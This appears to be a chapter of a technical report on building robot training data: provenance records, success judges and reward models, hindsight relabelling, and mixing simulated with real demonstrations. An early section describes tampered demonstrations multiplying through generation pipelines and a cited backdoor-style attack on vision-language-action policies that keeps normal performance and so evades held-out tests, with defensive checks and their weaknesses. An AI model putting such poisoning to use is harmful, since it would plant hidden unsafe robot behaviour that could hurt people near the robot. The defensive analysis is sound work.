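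When people teleoperate every demonstration, someone sees each scene and knows what the robot was supposed to do. In an automatic pipeline, one model can choose an object, another can write the task and a third can approve the result without anyone looking at the episode. Automation also multiplies mistakes, so at MimicGen's ratio one altered demonstration could lead to about 250 altered episodes. The program's success test would remove only the episodes that failed the task and would keep any that completed it dangerously. *!Imperio, smolVLA* also cites work showing that harmful content can spread through pipelines that produce synthetic data.

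Network access creates a more direct risk. Fortune (2026) carried a headline about a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. Similar access to a fleet of humanoids could expose private recordings and let an intruder change data before it reached the company.

### Checks and what they miss

The most widely useful precaution is to record where every episode came from. For a real episode, the record should include the site, the robot, the policy version and whoever supplied the labels. For a generated one, it should also identify the source photograph or demonstration, any downloaded objects and the version of each model involved. The team can then find everything that came from a suspect contributor or from a household that has withdrawn. But an intruder who controls the computer that writes these records can falsify them. The records are also personal data if they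 link episodes to an address, so the team should use a code for each home and store the list that matches codes to addresses separately.

Digital signatures show who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If someone replaced a 3D model of a drawer on a download site after its maker signed it, checking the signature would reveal the replacement. But a signature can't show that the maker was honest or that the file was sound when it was signed.

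Held-out checks test the policy on trusted scenes it was not trained on. They can reveal tampering that makes the robot clumsier in general, but they are likely to miss behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, because the trusted scenes may never include them. *AttackVLA* preserved normal performance, so a policy attacked in that way would pass such a test. A team can also train a second policy without one data source and compare the two, but this has the same weakness.

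People can also inspect a random sample of episodes. If a fraction f of the episodes is altered and a reviewer recognises an altered one with probability q, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

P = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

The table gives the sample needed for a 95% chance in a dataset of 77,000 episodes.

| Altered episodes | Reviewer recognises every one | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
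| 770 (1%) | about 300 | about 600 |
| 250 (0.3%) | about 920 | about 1,840 |

At 30 seconds per episode, the largest of these samples would take about 15 hours to review, which is reasonable for a dataset that took months to collect. Sampling each source separately is more efficient. If one contributor supplied 500 episodes and altered half of them, checking five of that contributor's episodes would give a 97% chance of including an altered one. The weak point is q, because a larger sample helps very little if altered episodes look normal to the reviewer.

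If a team discovers tampering after training, deleting the altered files won't repair the policy, just as deleting a withdrawn household's data doesn't remove its influence on the policy. The team has to return to a version from before the altered data arrived and retrain without that source. It should also check any episodes the affected policy collected, since the next policy may learn the unwanted behaviour from them.

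## Labelling what the robot did and whether it succeeded

An episode can be mislabelled even if nobody has tampered with it. If the robot drops the cup beside the drawer, the recording is still labelled with the instruction "put the cup in the drawer". Each episode therefore needs a description of what the robot did. Most pipelines also need to judge whether the robot carried out the instruction.

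### Describing what happened

A robot that fails at one task has often completed another. If it was supposed to put a cup in a drawer but pushed it ten centimetres to the left, the recording is still a good demonstration of pushing a cup to the left. Replacing the original instruction with a description of the actual outcome is called hindsight relabelling. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning technique that counts failed attempts as successes at a different goal. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022) introduced DIAL, an early system that used vision-language models to add instructions to robot data. SOAR does something similar with images, treating a later image from a recording as the goal.

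Relabelling does not make every failed attempt useful as training data. When a gripper closes on empty air, there is no useful action to describe, and "knock the glass off the table" may be an accurate label for a skill nobody wants. The label also has to describe the movement, not just the final scene. In one simulated attempt in *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), the cube ended up behind the bowl, as instructed, but only because the robot had moved the bowl. A label based on the last image would teach the policy to move the wrong object.

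A successful episode can also carry more than one description. Kim and colleagues, whose use of GPT-6 Astra to record demonstrations came up earlier, labelled the same simulated episodes at three levels of detail. For a task that involves filling a fruit bowl, the levels look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Whole task | Open the cabinet, put the apple and banana in the bowl, close the cabinet |
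| Subtask | Transfer the apple into the bowl |
| Single movement | Lift the apple |

They also described each stretch of movement in four ways: by how the arm and gripper move, by where the object goes, as a terse command, and as a casual phrase such as "pop it into the bowl".

Software identified the individual movements without using the video. It marked a release when the gripper opened and a grasp when the gripper closed. While the robot held something, the software classed mostly vertical motion as lifting or lowering and all other motion as carrying. These rules produced 27,113 segments from 4,100 episodes in the RoboCasa kitchen simulator, or between six and seven per episode. A language model, Opus 5, then wrote the descriptions.

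The next table shows how often policies trained with different labels completed ten multi-step kitchen tasks. In the first column of results, the policy received hand-written instructions, and the simulator's records determined when it moved on to the next instruction. In the second, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote the instructions, and a smaller model judged from the cameras when each step was complete.

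| Labels used in training | Hand-written instructions | Instructions from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| Whole task and subtask | 41.7% | 40.2% |
| Subtask in several wordings | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| All three levels | 45.6% | 44.0% |
| All three levels in several wordings | 51.7% | 48.5% |

The richest labels raised success by about ten percentage points over whole-task and subtask labels, with no extra robot time. Each figure covers 480 attempts, and the gain appeared in both training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences in the middle rows are less certain. All ten tasks also appeared in the training data, but the kitchens were new.

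Labels for single movements also made the policy better at following simple movement commands. A policy trained on subtask labels followed "move the arm down" in 11% of tests, while one trained on all three levels of label followed it in 78%. Using several wordings in the labels made the policy less sensitive to phrasing. When Fable 5 rephrased the instructions, success fell by up to 4.2 points for the policy with plain subtask labels and by no more than 0.9 points for the one with varied wording. *Same Goal, Different Words* shows how large this sensitivity can be in other policies. Placing mustard to the right of a box succeeded in 20 of 24 runs with one wording and in only two with an equivalent wording.

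These labels were easier to produce in simulation than they would be in a real kitchen, because the simulator's records identified the object in 97% of segments. A real pipeline would have to rely on a vision-language model. Kim and colleagues checked 50 segments themselves and agreed with the object's name in 48, which is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

### How reliable are success judges?

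A success judge is usually a vision-language model that receives the instruction and the recording and answers yes or no. RADAR, the system that plans each task together with its reversal, is typical. A language model turns "put the yellow ball on the blue plate" into a question about the scene, and a vision-language model answers it from the final image. Another model then reduces the answer to true or false, which prevents a rambling reply from being misread but can't correct a wrong one. RADAR uses the result to decide whether to save the episode and attempt the reset. Wang and colleagues say this design ensures the fidelity of the saved data, but they report no accuracy for the judge.

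*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, using the outcome labels provided by each source's collectors. About three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally, whereas in most earlier tests researchers had staged or constructed them.

They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. If s is the share of successes that the judge accepts and f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then

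balanced accuracy = (s + (1 − f)) / 2

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 however many failures the test contains. Ordinary accuracy can make a model look much better. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 80% of the attempts were failures. On 60 clips from the same collection, half of them successes, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

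The best judge in FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model, averaged 0.75. The five models trained to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Each also scored lower than the general model it was built from, although for two the gap was negligible. They probably scored lower because their specialised training taught them the look of particular robots and datasets.

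Scores varied greatly depending on what the judge had to see. Gemma scored 0.95 on one set of household tasks, but none of the 13 judges scored above 0.60 on an assembly board, where success depends on whether a small part is properly seated. After an informal look at the errors, Navasardyan and colleagues concluded that the judges usually notice when the robot handles the wrong object but often miss a slipped grasp or fingers that close on nothing.

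They also found that Gemma tended to declare success when the evidence was unclear. In one case a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's written reasoning considered whether the toy was inside or only at the opening, didn't settle the question, and still ended with a verdict of success. This evidence comes from reading a small share of one model's errors, and two of the specialised models lean heavily towards declaring failure. But Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar weakness, recognising only 40% of the failures in a set of 30 failed household attempts. More reasoning may not help, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

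Part of the problem is that the detail showing whether the robot succeeded may fill only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model mark the region containing that detail, then cropped the images to it. This raised Gemini's average score by just over two percentage points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote among the three best judges gave a similar gain at about three times the cost.

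FailBench did not include the most capable models of late 2026, so a team might now do better than 0.77. The filtering calculation shows how much better a judge would have to be.

### How many accepted episodes are real successes?

Suppose a robot succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and a team keeps only the episodes that the judge accepts. The share of kept episodes that are real successes is

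purity = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

FailBench's average doesn't reveal how the best judge's errors divide between successes and failures. If it is right 77% of the time on both, then s = 0.77 and f = 0.23. AutoRT's scripted picking succeeded 21% of the time and its human operators 82%, which gives the following for every 1,000 attempts:

| | Robot succeeds 21% of the time | Robot succeeds 82% of the time |
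|---|---|---|
| Real successes kept | 162 | 631 |
| Failures kept | 182 | 41 |
| Purity of the kept data | 47% | 94% |

The same judge produces a mostly clean dataset from the skilled operator's attempts, but more than half of the attempts it keeps from the weak script are failures. For a policy that succeeds 4.7% of the time, as RT-2 did in AutoRT, about 14% of the kept attempts would be real successes. The filtered data therefore has the highest share of failures when it comes from the weakest policies, which most need good examples.

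Filtering multiplies the odds that an episode is a success by s/f, the judge's acceptance rate for successes divided by its acceptance rate for failures. That ratio is about 3.3 here, whatever the robot's skill, so filtering raises the script's odds from 21 to 79 to slightly below even. For 90% of the script's kept episodes to be successes, s/f would have to be about 34. A judge that still accepted 77% of successes could then accept only about 2% of failures, instead of 23%.

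Balanced accuracy alone can't identify such a judge. The three judges in the next table all have a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Purity at 21% | Purity at 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 77% | 23% | 47% | 94% |
| Leans towards success | 94% | 40% | 38% | 91% |
| Strict | 60% | 6% | 73% | 98% |

The strict judge is clearly better for filtering demonstrations, even though it discards 40% of the real successes. Running the robot for longer can replace those successes, but failures that enter the dataset are hard to find later. So the bias towards success that Navasardyan and colleagues describe is the more harmful error here.

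The calculation assumes that a judge is equally accurate on every policy. But a weak policy may fail in obvious ways, such as missing the cup, while a better one may leave the cup a centimetre short. The judge's accuracy could then fall as the policy improves, so a team can't measure it once and rely on that figure in later rounds.

### Scoring progress instead of success

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If nobody has written code to compute it, a model can assign the score from a video of the attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to rate videos from 1 (no progress towards the instruction) to 5 (complete). They chose a scale because, in simulated tests, policies learned markedly faster from a model's progress scores than from its yes-or-no judgements of success.

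Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues made more by reversing hindsight relabelling. They kept the video of a successful episode but changed the instruction to one the robot had not carried out, such as pairing a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

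The larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, slightly lower than GPT-5 mini's 0.69. The more useful test used the larger model's scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks it hadn't seen.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

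With 20 trials for each figure, RoboReward's gains are too large to be luck, although the exact gap between it and the human reward is uncertain. An imperfect judge can evidently still improve a policy. But on FailBench, RoboReward averaged only 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the general model it was built on, so success on two tasks doesn't show that it would work on another team's robot.

Some of these models do not reliably detect when the robot has handled the wrong object. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example in which the robot should have put an onion in a pot but put an egg on the pot instead. The correct score was 1, but the two RoboReward models gave it 4 and 5. The example was chosen to show the advantage of a competing model, but results on FailBench also suggest this weakness. On a set in which half the failures involved the wrong object, RoboReward 8B scored 0.52, barely above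 chance, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79.

*CriticHack* (2026) measured the problem in Robometer, another reward model, using 3,584 attempts in which the robot's task was to open the middle drawer. Correct attempts scored 0.68 on average, and attempts that opened a different drawer scored 0.62. Changing the instruction to name the top drawer raised the score for videos of the middle drawer opening to 0.75, although they no longer matched the instruction. Scores fell sharply when the instruction was unrelated, so they depend on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer opens. Training a policy on these scores would reward it almost as much for opening the wrong drawer as for opening the right one.

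*TOPReward* (2026) scored each video against the instructions for 20 tasks. After normalisation, Robometer gave the correct instruction 15% of the total score, compared with 5% by chance. TOPReward's method, which reads the reward from the probabilities a general model assigns to its next word, gave it 42%. Any team can run a small version of this test by scoring a few successful videos with the wrong object in the instruction.

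### The same video, a different verdict

Scores can also change when an instruction is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,390 real recordings with 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. In one example, a model gave the same video opposite scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

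The models sometimes scored the same recording as a failure under one wording and as a success under another. When the rewording described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, this happened with 61% of recordings for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The two RoboReward models were the most consistent, at 9% and 11%, but the recordings came from RoboReward's own benchmark, which probably gave them an advantage.

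A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, one that rejects everything never contradicts itself. But when each model picked the best of 20 attempts, the more consistent models generally picked better ones. Averaging the scores over several wordings reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them. About seven wordings were enough to reveal most of the contradictions, so a team can test its judge this way without many extra queries and treat any episode with conflicting verdicts as undecided.

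### A judge trained for one robot

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) shows that training a judge on a team's own kind of robot can make it more accurate on that robot. RoboJev is an open model that takes ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success. On 268 new recordings of the SO-101 arm, which was well represented in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for the model it was built from. On 459 recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it scored 78.2%, slightly below the original model's 79.4%.

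If a robot succeeds 21% of the time, and successes and failures are mislabelled at the same rate, about 84% of the kept episodes would be real successes at 95.2% accuracy, but only about 49% at 78.2%. A published accuracy is therefore of little use to a team whose robot or cameras differ from those in the test. RoboJev's may also be slightly too high, because Chen had looked at the test sets while developing it.

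GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the same SO-101 recordings from four frames, without any training on that robot. In FailBench, the two best judges scored 0.71 and 0.78 on other recordings from the same collection. The episodes differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that newer frontier models are better judges than those in FailBench. For large collections, RoboJev's advantage is price. At Chen's estimate of $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, judging 77,000 episodes would cost about $15 in computing, not counting video processing. A person who spent 15 seconds on each episode would need about 320 hours.

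Chen's results are also evidence against judging success from the final image alone, as RADAR does. On the unfamiliar recordings, the chance that RoboJev rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure fell from 89% to 78% when it saw only the last frame.

### Checks that cameras and models can't replace

Robots already record some signals that a camera can't. If the fingers close completely, the gripper is not holding a cup, even if it appears to be in the image. Force readings can help with insertions and tight lids, where visual judges do worst. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but none of the judges used them. These signals need interpreting too, since a sudden rise in force could mean that a peg has reached the bottom of its hole or that it has jammed at the edge. *Contact Harness* (2026) therefore gives a model force and touch readings along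 with the images and the current stage of the task. Its robot completed 96.7% of attempts at six simulated contact tasks, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model's judgements were correct.

A second camera can show what is hidden from the first, provided the judge uses it. In one FailBench recording, grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other views showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views and still labelled the attempt a success. Judging each view separately and requiring agreement would reveal such conflicts. If the errors from two views were independent, this rule would raise purity in the 21% case from 47% to about 75%. The real gain would be smaller, because a poorly lit or ambiguous scene can cause errors from both angles.

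Judges should also be able to abstain, because a yes-or-no answer on an ambiguous clip is a guess. One person labelled 200 community videos for Chen's tests and found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. With a judge that outputs a probability, as RoboJev does, a team can keep only episodes above a high threshold, but it has to set that threshold on recordings from its own robot. RoboJev's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 on unfamiliar robots. If a third of 77,000 episodes were unclear, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take more than 200 hours, so leaving them out is usually more practical.

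People still have to check a random sample of episodes, because no automatic score shows how clean a particular dataset is. Accepted episodes are the most informative to check, because the share that really succeeded is the dataset's purity. Reviewing 100 of them takes less than an hour and estimates purity to within about ten percentage points. If a reviewer finds no failures in 60, the true failure rate among accepted episodes is probably below 5%. A smaller sample of rejected episodes shows whether the judge is wrongly rejecting a whole category of success, such as cups placed at the back of the drawer.

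The reviewer should sample each task separately and see every camera view and the gripper readings. If a judge is nearly perfect at "pick up the sponge" but poor at "close the lid", its overall average can still look good, particularly if the dataset contains many more sponge examples than lid examples.

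## Choosing the training mix: variety, correctness and real data

Once a team has labelled its episodes, it has to decide which ones to train on and how often to use each. A policy trained on a thousand clean recordings of one cup and one drawer will learn little about other kitchens. If the recordings instead come from a thousand kitchens, they may include too few examples of any one task, and many may show the robot failing.

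### How projects measure variety

To measure the variety of AutoRT's instructions, Ahn and colleagues used a language model that turns each sentence into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Every vector has length 1, so the distance between two of them is

d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. Two identical instructions are 0 apart, and two unrelated ones, at right angles, are 1.414 apart. The table gives the average distance for tasks from three earlier projects and from two versions of AutoRT.

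| Source of the tasks | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Language Table | 0.988 |
| BC-Z | 1.070 |
| RT-1 | 1.073 |
| AutoRT, scenes described by PaLI | 1.100 |
| AutoRT, scenes described by FlexCap | 1.137 |

The two AutoRT versions differ only in the vision-language model that describes the scene. FlexCap describes objects in more detail, especially their colours, which leads to tasks such as "pick up the blue and yellow object". Part of its higher score may therefore come from colour words, which don't change what the robot does.

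Ahn and colleagues also scored how much each new episode's images differed from those of earlier episodes. They turned the first and last image of each episode into a vector, sorted the earlier episodes into 1,000 clusters, and used the new episode's distance from the nearest cluster centre as its score. Episodes from all three AutoRT controllers scored higher than RT-1's, and teleoperated episodes scored highest. The score doesn't take into account anything between the first and last images, including the movement.

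Wang and colleagues measured the variety of RoboGen's tasks in three ways. They used Self-BLEU to measure how many words and phrases each task description shares with the others in the set. They also measured how similar the descriptions are in meaning and how similar the starting scenes look. Lower scores mean more variety on all three.

| Task set | Tasks | Self-BLEU | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of scene images |
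|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | 106 | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
| Behavior-100 | 100 | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.389 |
| RLBench | 106 | 0.317 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
| MetaWorld | 50 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.517 |
| GenSim | 70 | 0.378 | 0.288 | 0.717 |
| ManiSkill2 | 20 | 0.674 | 0.194 | 0.332 |

RoboGen has the best score in every column, but its lead on Self-BLEU is small. ManiSkill2 comes last on Self-BLEU and second on meaning, possibly because its descriptions use the same phrases for quite different tasks. RoboGen's large lead on images may come partly from the extra objects that GPT-4 adds to each scene. A lamp in the background changes the image without necessarily changing how the robot opens the microwave.

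None of these scores measures variety of movement. "Pick sponge", "pick can" and "pick chip bag" are different instructions, but AutoRT's script, which produced 95% of the episodes, uses the same movement for all of them. Ahn and colleagues expect variety of movement to become the next bottleneck in robot data. Wang and colleagues judged the variety of RoboGen's movements only by looking at examples.

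In a pilot study by Ahn and colleagues, the robot spoke the image score of each episode aloud, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise it. Photographs show crooked tables, upturned recycling bins, objects on chairs and more clutter. Some clutter is probably useful, since real homes have it, but few people will ask a robot to work around an upturned bin. Ahn and colleagues present the changes as a benefit of quick feedback, but they don't report whether a policy learned more from these scenes.

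A more useful measure would compare the hand's path relative to the object across episodes, which is what MimicGen copies from one scene to another. If a thousand instructions produce only three kinds of path, a robot trained on the dataset learns only three movements. A table of successful episodes by task, room and object would also show gaps that an average hides.

### More scenes or more demonstrations?

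*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested which kind of variety helps a policy work in new places. People used hand-held grippers to record two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They made about 120 recordings in each of 32 environments, with a different object in every environment. The researchers then trained policies on different numbers of environments and fractions of the recordings. They tested each policy in eight new environments, with two new objects and five trials in each.

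Adding environments and objects improved the results throughout, but adding demonstrations soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment, or about 400 in total with 8 environments, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made little difference with 16.

Four people then spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two new tasks. The resulting policies folded towels successfully in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%, again in new environments with new objects.

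These results suggest varying the rooms and objects while keeping the list of tasks short, to reduce the conflict between variety and having enough examples. AutoRT also varied the tasks, spreading its roughly 18,000 successes over thousands of instructions. The same number would cover about 11 tasks at 1,600 demonstrations each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoRT, because a policy trained on many tasks can use what it learns from one in another, while the scaling study trained a separate policy for each task. Harder tasks may also need more than 50 demonstrations per room.

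Some of the variety can come from a simulator. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared policies trained only on real demonstrations with policies also trained on simulated ones, which had more varied objects and starting positions. Adding the simulated demonstrations raised the success rate on objects missing from the real ones from 33% to 50% for a robot arm and from 10% to 80% for a humanoid. When the real demonstrations left out the middle of the work area, adding simulated ones raised the success rate there from 11% to 28% for the arm and from 43% to 100% for the humanoid.

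### When failures belong in the data

Plain imitation trains a policy to copy every recorded movement, whether or not it was correct. Suppose the hand closes around the cup in 80% of the episodes and five centimetres short of it in the other 20%, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two cases. A policy that minimises squared error will learn the average, so the hand will close one centimetre short every time. Diffusion Policy and similar methods learn the distribution of movements instead of the average, so they would miss the cup about one time in five.

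The World-VLA-Loop experiments showed that a world model needs those misses in its training data. A success judge needs them too. A team can therefore store every attempt, then include the failures when training the world model and the judge but leave them out of the data for imitation.

How strictly to filter the imitation set depends on how many episodes each scene has. In the Grounded-Dreamer experiments, which used 50 episodes per task, verifying all of them instead of half roughly doubled the success rate. The scaling study suggests that discarding good episodes does little harm in a room with more than about 50. These results favour a strict filter for rooms with many episodes.

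The same filter can remove nearly all the data from a difficult room. For example, suppose a robot makes 400 attempts in each of two kitchens, and the judge accepts 60% of successes and 6% of failures.

| | Easy kitchen | Hard kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's success rate | 21% | 5% |
| Successes kept | 50 | 12 |
| Failures kept | 19 | 23 |

The easy kitchen ends up with enough good examples. In the hard one, about two-thirds of the accepted episodes are failures, although the judge is equally accurate in both kitchens. Loosening the filter there would add failures faster than successes. It would be better to have a person record 50 demonstrations in the hard kitchen and leave out the robot's own attempts. The team would miss this problem if it looked only at totals for the whole dataset.

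### What share should be generated?

In co-training, the software draws each training example from either the real or the generated set, with fixed odds. If α is the share drawn from the generated set, N is the number of real episodes and M the number of generated ones, each real episode appears

r = (1 − α)M / (αN)

times as often as each generated one, provided that the episodes are equally long. Simply pooling the two sets gives r = 1.

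Maddukuri and colleagues varied this share on a task in which a humanoid moved a cup from a plate to the table. They had 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. A generated share of 99% worked best, with a 95% success rate. An even split did less well, and raising the share to 99.5% and 99.9% cut success to as little as 60%.

Pooling these two sets would already make the mix 98% simulated, so at 99% each real demonstration still appears about half as often as each simulated one. With an even split, each real one appears 50 times as often, so the policy sees the same 20 recordings over and over. At 99.9%, each real demonstration appears only a twentieth as often as each simulated one.

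*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a wider comparison, with 50 demonstrations from the target setting and about 3,000 generated ones per task. It first used a second simulator setting in place of the real world, which allowed 200 tests of each trained policy. The best results came with generated shares from 70% to 98.4%, or r from about 26 down to 1. It then tested three of the shares on a real robot, with 30 trials per task.

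| Generated share | Assembling a nut | Clearing away a mug | Hanging a mug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 8 | 6 | 25 of 90 |
| 70% | 16 | 7 | 7 | 30 of 90 |
| 90% | 11 | 9 | 13 | 33 of 90 |
| 98.4% (pooled) | 17 | 16 | 8 | 41 of 90 |

Lei and colleagues report an average of 15.3 successes in 30, or 51%, but they chose the best share for each task after seeing the test results. A team that had chosen pooling in advance would have got 46%. Pooling is probably better than using real data alone, but its advantage over the other two shares could be due to chance, and hanging a mug worked best with a 90% share.

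Other projects also train on a large share of generated data. *HyperSim* (2026) sets the share just below 100%. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) compared training mixes with one and five simulated episodes per real episode. With five, the XR-1 policy's success rate on real robots rose from 0.8 to 0.9 on one difficult task and from 0.5 to 0.7 on another. But the extra episodes increased both the amount of data and the simulated share, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. ACT, a different kind of policy, never completed either task with any mixture.

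Other things matter besides the share. Lei and colleagues argue that a policy has to recognise what a simulated cup and a real one have in common, and still tell whether it is in the simulator or the real world. A policy that treats the two cups as unrelated learns nothing from the simulated one, while a policy that can't tell them apart may use a movement that works only in the simulator. In one of their tests, the target setting looked like the simulator but had different friction, weights and sizes. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse there than in a setting where both the physics and the appearance differed.

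Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, that some visible difference between the simulated and real images improved the policy. Their study covered a single task and included more than 800 real trials.

Lei and colleagues therefore labelled each episode as simulated or real, and trained the rest of the policy's internal representation to be similar for both. In the pooled results, the policy succeeded in 52 of 90 real trials with this method, compared with 41 without it. Any team that already records where each episode came from can easily add these labels.

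It is worth matching the simulated camera's position to the real one's. When Maddukuri and colleagues left the simulated camera in its default position, success fell from 95% to 70% on the humanoid's cup task and from 67% to 56% on a task with the robot arm. Unlike a different wall colour, a different camera position changes where a cup at a given distance appears in the image, so the policy learns the wrong link between what it sees and how far to reach.

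### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team has 40 hours of people's time to train a robot to put a cup in a drawer, in kitchens it has never seen. The following figures are assumptions:

- A real demonstration takes 2 minutes, including the reset.
- Moving to a new kitchen and setting up takes 20 minutes.
- Building a simulated version of the task and recording a few demonstrations in it takes 10 hours, after which software generates 6,000 more.
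- Comparing three mixtures, with 60 real trials of 2 minutes each, takes 6 hours.

At 50 demonstrations per kitchen, each kitchen takes 2 hours. The effect of adding kitchens can be estimated from the mouse-placing task in the scaling study. That policy scored 0.933 out of 1 with 32 environments, and the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. A curve through these two points gives

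score ≈ 1 − 0.067 × (32/x)^0.53

for x environments. Four times as many environments would therefore roughly halve the distance to a perfect score.

| Plan | Kitchens | Real demonstrations | Generated demonstrations | Estimated score from the real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few kitchens, 230 demonstrations in each | 5 | 1,150 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Many kitchens, 50 in each | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Fewer kitchens plus simulation | 12 | 600 | 6,000 | 0.89 |

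The first plan yields the most real demonstrations and the lowest score. Choosing between the other two is harder. To make up for the eight missing kitchens, the simulated data would have to reduce the remaining shortfall by about a quarter. In the real trials by Lei and colleagues, pooling reduced failures by about that much, from 65 to 49. Maddukuri and colleagues found a larger reduction, but both groups started with only 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Simulated data would probably help less when added to 600 real demonstrations from 12 kitchens.

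For this one task, the team might as well spend all its time in real kitchens. If it plans to teach the robot five more tasks in the same simulated kitchen, simulation becomes the better choice, because the work of building that kitchen is spread over all the tasks. If the cup is full of water, the simulator will be less reliable and the case for real kitchens is stronger.

A team that does use simulation could try r = 1, 3 and 10, which here means generated shares of 91%, 77% and 50%. Sixty trials can't reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 70% one, so if the results are close, pooling is a reasonable default. The team still needs these trials because the scaling study found that a policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations often didn't match its performance on the robot.

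The estimated scores are rough because they include partial credit, come from a different task, and rely on a prediction that nobody had tested when the study appeared. The preference for 20 kitchens over five is more reliable because it depends only on the finding that demonstrations beyond about 50 per room add little. If moving to a new kitchen took four hours instead of 20 minutes, the team would reach only seven kitchens at 50 demonstrations each, and generated variety would be more useful.

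### Can generated data replace real data?

Goldberg distrusts simulated contact and wants robots to collect data while doing useful work. Wang and colleagues say RoboGen can produce an endless stream of demonstrations. They accept that the gap between simulation and reality limits their approach, but expect that gap to keep narrowing. Maddukuri and colleagues, who include Goldberg, take a middle position, using simulation to supplement real demonstrations.

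Their results suggest that simulation is useful for manipulation. Across six real tasks, average success rose from 45.3% with real data alone to 83.2% with simulated data added. Much of this gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average still rises from 52% to 80%. Simulated data made earlier, without these real tasks in mind, also raised the six-task average, to 76.8%, although it included similar versions of all three robot-arm tasks. Simulation also helped with the nut and mug tasks chosen by Lei and colleagues, which need more precise control than ordinary picking and placing, though the robot still failed more than half the time with pooled data.

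The evidence for doing without real data is much weaker. Wei and colleagues found that the gains from simulated data levelled off, and that real data raised that plateau. Grounded-Dreamer comes closest to replacing real demonstrations, but leaving out its last five human demonstrations per task lowered success by about 10 percentage points. Adding DreamGen's generated episodes brought less than a third of the gain that adding real ones did.

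Maddukuri and colleagues suggest that video models could supply data for tasks with cloth and liquids, which simulators handle badly. But Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world models for manipulation that a plausible video can still show contact incorrectly, and a simulator is little help in checking videos of these tasks.

These studies also leave out some of the human work behind the simulated data. For each task with the robot arm, Maddukuri and colleagues recorded 50 real demonstrations, but people also recorded 100 in the simulator for the software to multiply. A fairer comparison would have given the policy trained only on real data another 100 real demonstrations, plus as many as people could have recorded in the time it took to build the simulated scenes.

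This objection applies less to the humanoid results. For each task, people recorded 20 real demonstrations and only 10 simulated ones. The software generated 1,000 demonstrations from the simulated ones, and these raised average success from 60% to 83%. Ten more real demonstrations might have produced some of that gain, but probably not all of it.

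## Testing the policy and deciding whether to run another round

The decisive test of a data-generation loop is to run the policy on a real robot, with objects and rooms that appear nowhere in the training data. A kitchen does not count as new if someone has photographed it for the first frame of a generated video or rebuilt it in a simulator.

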